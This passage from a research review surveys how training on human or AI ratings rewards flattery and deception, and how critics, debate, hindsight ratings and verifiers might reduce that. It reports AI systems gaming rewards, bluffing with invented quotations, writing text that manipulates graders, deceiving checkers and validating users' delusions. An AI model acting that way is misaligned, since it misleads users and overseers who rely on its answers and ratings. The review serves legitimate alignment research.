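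An annotator also has less at stake than a user. A user who wants to hear that a risky plan is clever may reward that praise. An annotator reading the same exchange doesn't share that wish, and probably has guidelines that forbid encouraging drug use or theft. Signs of vulnerability in the conversation would then not predict a higher rating for harmful encouragement, and might predict a lower one.

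The contrast between annotators and users does not apply when annotators have the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did to produce the HH-RLHF data. Their messages could reveal who they were and what they liked. The contrast also does not apply when annotators and users lack the same information. An annotator who sees only a booking assistant's final message is as likely as the customer to believe that the booking went through.

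Putting a reward model between users and the language model doesn't necessarily prevent targeting either. If the reward model reads the conversation before scoring a reply, it can learn that people who write in a certain way tend to like certain kinds of replies. The language model could then learn to target those people without receiving ratings directly from them.

User ratings also have advantages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for training on real users' reactions because annotators following a company's guidelines may reward answers that ordinary people find unhelpful. Their study at Meta is one of the few public accounts of such training.

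### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can give a reply a heart, called a Love reaction, and do so for about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive one. Its input included up to ten turns of the conversation as well as the reply, so in principle it could have learned to distinguish between kinds of user. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of Love reactions.

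The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a reward for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and one for safety, with a weight of 0.3, both learned from annotators' comparisons. The versions differed in the weight on the predicted reaction, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the weight of 0.1 increased Love reactions by 9.7% and the weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%. If the original rate was about 0.1%, the 28% increase is roughly three extra Love reactions for every 10,000 replies.

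The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. With too much optimisation pressure, the model also learned to end its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so the reward model had apparently learned to associate goodbyes with hearts. This was reward hacking, but not a very sinister form, since a repetitive farewell doesn't make anyone believe a false answer.

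More worryingly, the reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal. According to the summary of the results, training preserved helpfulness and safety, but the detailed comparison showed that both versions trained on the reaction had lower safety scores, and that helpfulness fell further as the reaction was given more weight. The researchers judged the moderate version a reasonable compromise. They did not report whether it treated lonely or dependent users differently, although the hearts tended to cluster in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and bonding with the AI.

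### What do vulnerable people approve of?

The simulated therapy experiment assumed that some people reward replies that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, provides evidence about real users. It used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, through a system designed to protect privacy.

The researchers looked for conversations that might leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. In some of the worst examples, the assistant repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that a coordinated conspiracy was watching them. The severe form of each problem appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In about one in 300, the user showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Including moderate cases, about 31,000 conversations,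 or 2% of the total, showed signs of vulnerability.

That matches the smallest group in the simulated experiment, but vulnerable users are not necessarily the ones whose approval can be won by manipulation. Someone in crisis may give flattery a thumbs down, and someone contented may love it. The classifier's results are more useful here because they show that a model could recognise vulnerability from a single conversation. On a test set, more than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. Real messages therefore often contain the clues a model would need to target people.

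The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users had gone against their own values by acting on the assistant's advice or judgements, often because they had come to regret it. Users may therefore approve of harmful conversations unless they notice the harm.

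This makes it more believable that some real ratings reward harmful replies, which the 2024 experiment had to assume. But it does not show that the harmful part earned the approval, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and Sharma and colleagues could not observe how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Harmful conversations were also more common among vulnerable users. The assistant may have targeted them, but these users also discussed different problems and asked for validation more often, so the pattern could arise even if the assistant answered identical requests the same way for everyone.

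The study also roughly compares user ratings with a broader preference model. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used best-of-N sampling with a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stronger selection changed the share of harmful replies little. The preference model therefore lacked the bias that the raw thumbs data suggested, but it did not correct harmful behaviour either. The AI grader that labelled the replies was noisy.

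Neither study of real users compared how a model responds to the same request from an easily swayed person and a more resistant one, before and after training on actual ratings. A company could run this test without exposing anyone to a manipulative model. It could train one version on ratings it already holds and another without them, then give both the same requests with different user profiles in the laboratory.

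## Does the effect shrink when the scoring is changed?

If people approve wrong answers because they overlook faults or cannot check claims, they should approve fewer when they are better informed. This section considers changes to what the scorer knows when giving the score. Developers can instead adjust the training signal after scoring, as with Shapira and colleagues' penalty for agreement or Williams and colleagues' filtering of user feedback.

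A full test would first have people rate outputs under the new conditions, then train a model on those ratings and check whether people approve fewer of its mistakes. The main studies with real people each cover only one of these steps. Critiques and debates improved people's judgements, but the researchers did not train a model on those judgements. People did better with models trained on hindsight ratings or trained to give checkable answers, but the training scores came from other models rather than people.

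### A critic that reads the answer first

A rater who has missed a bug may still recognise it when somebody points it out. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to point out bugs. Contractors at OpenAI inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then ranked several critiques of each altered program. Because they had inserted the bugs themselves, they could tell which critiques identified them. The researchers trained the critic on these rankings with RLHF. The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

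The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% of the answers received similarly low ratings.

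This comparison makes the critic look better than it was, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. If it flagged a quarter of the answers, it would have exposed problems in 6% of all answers, no more than a second person found unaided. There was also no answer key, so a critique that convinced a contractor of a nonexistent fault would have counted as a success. The critic did invent bugs, and it raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques removed some of these errors and objections and still produced more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could remove some human biases while introducing new ones, which training might then reinforce.

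When problems have known answers, researchers can see which kind of error a critic prevents. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with AI judges instead of human ones. A stronger model wrote a solution and defended it to a weaker judge, either alone or with a critic that could agree or disagree. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic cut the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

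The critic did not help in the other two pairings, where it was hardly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also checked solutions for themselves much less often once they had a critique to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but people could plausibly fail in the same way, since a tired annotator might well read the critique instead of the program.

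### Two models argue before a human judge

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the critic also has an answer to defend. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. Debate is meant to make false answers harder to defend, because an opponent is looking for their flaws.

According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an early experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text the judges could not see, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. By contrast, *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments with a single adviser, a set-up known as consultancy, in which stronger advisers won more agreement but left judges less accurate. Later studies in which judges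 and debaters had the same information found smaller benefits from debate, or none.

Carro and colleagues asked people about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", without hiding a text from them. One group chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group instead questioned a single adviser, which argued for the false statement in half the sessions, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers intended this second condition to resemble ordinary RLHF.

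The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started below chance and so had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, which could be due to chance, because the reported percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people and therefore a standard error of nearly 8 points. After reading a debate in which a capable model argued against the false statement, 42% of participants still chose it.

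Pooling several participants' votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among participants did not improve accuracy beyond what the debate had achieved. Confidence was also a better guide to accuracy than it had been after the ordinary explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' study. Participants who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time, although only 28% of judgements were that confident.

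*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for debate over one-sided advice, using claims about COVID-19. People with mainstream views and people with sceptical views were both more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. The accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a lone adviser argued against what they already believed. This suggests that some of the harm from one-sided scoring comes from having no opposing adviser, and that it can affect better-informed raters too.

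### Training on the outcome of debates

Better judgements are useful to a developer only if they survive training, since training reinforces whatever the judge still rewards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on hard mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Here a small Gemini model read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the solution's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the model being trained also wrote a critique for the judge to read, and the critique's reward was one minus the solution's. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solution earned 0.75 and the critique 0.25.

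Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's verdicts became steadily less related to whether the answers were correct. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. A model rewarded from an answer key reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

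The critic also needed restraining. In early runs the judge was swayed by length, so the critic's critiques grew longer until it won almost every exchange. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle mistakes properly. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic learned to bluff, sometimes with made-up quotations. Letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers constrain them.

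In another experiment, the judge compared two solutions without any critic. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than one that scored solutions one at a time, because the judge's choices depended on more than correctness. Side-by-side comparison is the usual format for collecting human preferences, though human raters may behave differently from an AI judge. These experiments show that debate can protect an AI judge during training, but none of them used human raters, so it is unclear whether debate would protect a person.

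### Rating the advice after the purchase

The simulated shoppers described earlier rated their assistant before learning what they had bought, so it was rewarded for making false promises. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues removed this incentive by having simulated shoppers rate the conversation after learning how the purchase turned out.

The method uses a model to simulate consequences, which avoids waiting for real ones or exposing anyone to bad ones. The customer makes a choice, the simulator predicts the outcome, and the customer then compares the conversations knowing that outcome. The simulator does not need the conversation as input, so a false promise cannot change its prediction. The promise might still affect what the customer buys, but the customer will discover that it was false.

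Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 on 200 people recruited online, half using a model trained on immediate ratings and half using one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants asked about products by choosing from fixed options, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant before and after learning whether the product met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
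|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The regret rate measures how often buyers chose to return what they had bought. Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two assistants almost equally, so a developer could not have used their immediate ratings to tell which one was misleading them. Once they knew the outcome, their ratings of the two differed clearly. This is the strongest evidence with real people that changing when a model's answers are scored changes how much it misleads them, although a language model supplied the training feedback for both assistants.

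The advantage of a later rating depends on how much the rater has learned by then. Participants who bought nothing received no new information, so a model could still talk people out of good purchases without being found out. A short delay can even make things worse. In Williams and colleagues' simulation of risky first-time actions, harmful advice scored well because the user's first experience was good. The simulator may also overrate some choices, even if flattery doesn't influence it, and a model could earn higher scores by steering people towards those choices.

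Shopping is an easy case because one fact settles whether the purchase was suitable. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice, but acknowledge that decisions with long chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulation. A simulator that reliably predicts how a career change or a medical treatment will turn out would be hard to build.

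### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Another approach changes the answers so that a rater with limited time can find their faults. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the model's programs became harder to read after training, and raters missed more of their bugs. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make solutions easier to read by rewarding those that a small model could verify.

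The method trains three kinds of model in turn. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover is rewarded for incorrect solutions that fool it. The next verifier then trains on the solutions that fooled the previous one. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate.

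The researchers then asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The improvement suggests that an answer written for a weak checker is also easier for a hurried person to check. People may not have approved fewer incorrect solutions, though, because accuracy also rises when they recognise more correct ones. The decline shows that tricks learned against a small model can work on people, but the sneaky prover was deliberately trained to deceive, unlike models in ordinary RLHF.

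The method needs an answer key to train the verifier, so it is most useful where correct answers are known in training but people will have to check new answers without help. Asking for a clearer layout is a poor substitute, because tidy steps can make a solution look checked without making it easier to check. When Kenton and colleagues told their solver to write short numbered steps, without adding a critic, accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary version and then dropped quickly.

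### Rewarding correct answers directly

When a program can check an answer against a known solution, the answer doesn't have to persuade anyone. The solver in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did best under this kind of reward. In Wen and colleagues' study, which used real raters, people's false positive rate rose much less for control models trained on correctness than for models trained on the original rewards.

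An automatic test still checks only what its designer included. The reward that produced misleading programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment was automatic, but it ran only the two easiest tests. Elasky and colleagues chose a rebuilt set of programming problems partly because its additional tests let fewer wrong programs through than the original tests did.

Checking only the final answer can also give full reward to a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. Kenton and colleagues found, but could not explain, that the gap between rewards on training problems and on new problems was much larger with an answer key than with an AI judge. Rewards based on an answer key can therefore overstate what a model has learned, even if they remove its incentive to win over a judge.

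### Do AI judges remove the weakness or move it?

AI judges don't get tired, and they have more knowledge than most raters. In Carro and colleagues' study, several commercial models answered about 85% of the questions correctly before they were given any argument, while people did little better than guessing. A developer who replaced those people with one of those models would at first reward far fewer wrong answers.

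But AI judges can also be persuaded to abandon correct answers. After one-sided advice, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. Debate did not reliably help. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, made little difference to most other commercial models, and lowered the accuracy of a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When the researchers gave copies of one model opposing beliefs and let them confer, copies in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. Panels of different models did not show this pattern.

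Some of these weaknesses resemble people's. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 AI judges on wrong solutions to mathematics problems, adding persuasive language such as flattery, pity and appeals to authority. All 14 were notably susceptible and often gave the wrong solutions inflated scores. The added language had no bearing on whether the solutions were correct, so this is direct evidence that wording can raise an AI judge's score for a wrong solution.

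That study added the persuasion by hand, but Liu and colleagues showed that models can learn to exploit such weaknesses through training alone. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then trained other models to score well with those judges. When the judges scored outputs without reasoning first, every trained model eventually got high scores from its own judge and poor ones from the large model. Bigger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. Giving the judges written rubrics made them agree more with the large model on existing outputs, but models trained against these judges still exploited them in much the same way.

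One model trained against a judge that reasoned before scoring stopped attempting the tasks and instead produced text designed to influence whoever graded it. The researchers discovered this when they read the outputs. Until then, reasoning judges had seemed to solve the problem, because the models trained against them also scored highly with gpt-oss-120b. That model's outputs also won about 90% of comparisons on a public creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. Rewriting the large judge's instructions to warn against the tactic did not stop it.

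An output that ignored the request would hardly have fooled a person. AI judges therefore shift part of the problem from mistakes that people share to mistakes that people could often spot if they looked. This is an improvement if somebody does look. When one model trains against a second and a third reports the results, all three may miss a failure that a person would find in a few minutes of reading. More worryingly, the Wen experiment and the sneaky prover show that tactics learned against an automatic scorer can also work on people.

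### Where no check is available

Nearly all these experiments use questions with known answers, because researchers need an answer key to count how often wrong answers are approved. Kenton and colleagues kept their key out of training and used it only to measure the results. They say that tasks without a key include summarising very long documents, open-ended research and value judgements, and they expect a judge to find persuasive or flattering arguments harder to resist on these tasks than in mathematics. Elasky and colleagues add creative writing and the design of scientific experiments to the list of tasks without a key.

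These tasks lack a check for different reasons. A long summary has a right answer in principle, and experts with enough time could test a sample of its claims. It may take years of work to learn whether a research plan was good, so ratings made in hindsight would come too late to train the model that wrote it. Informed people may never agree on a hard legal case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how readily AI judges changed their decisions in such cases when the arguments changed. It deliberately sets no ideal level of persuadability, because a judge that no argument could move would be as useless as one that any argument could move. A critic or an opponent can still make sure that the rater hears the best objection in these cases, but no separate measure of quality shows whether the rater was right to accept it.
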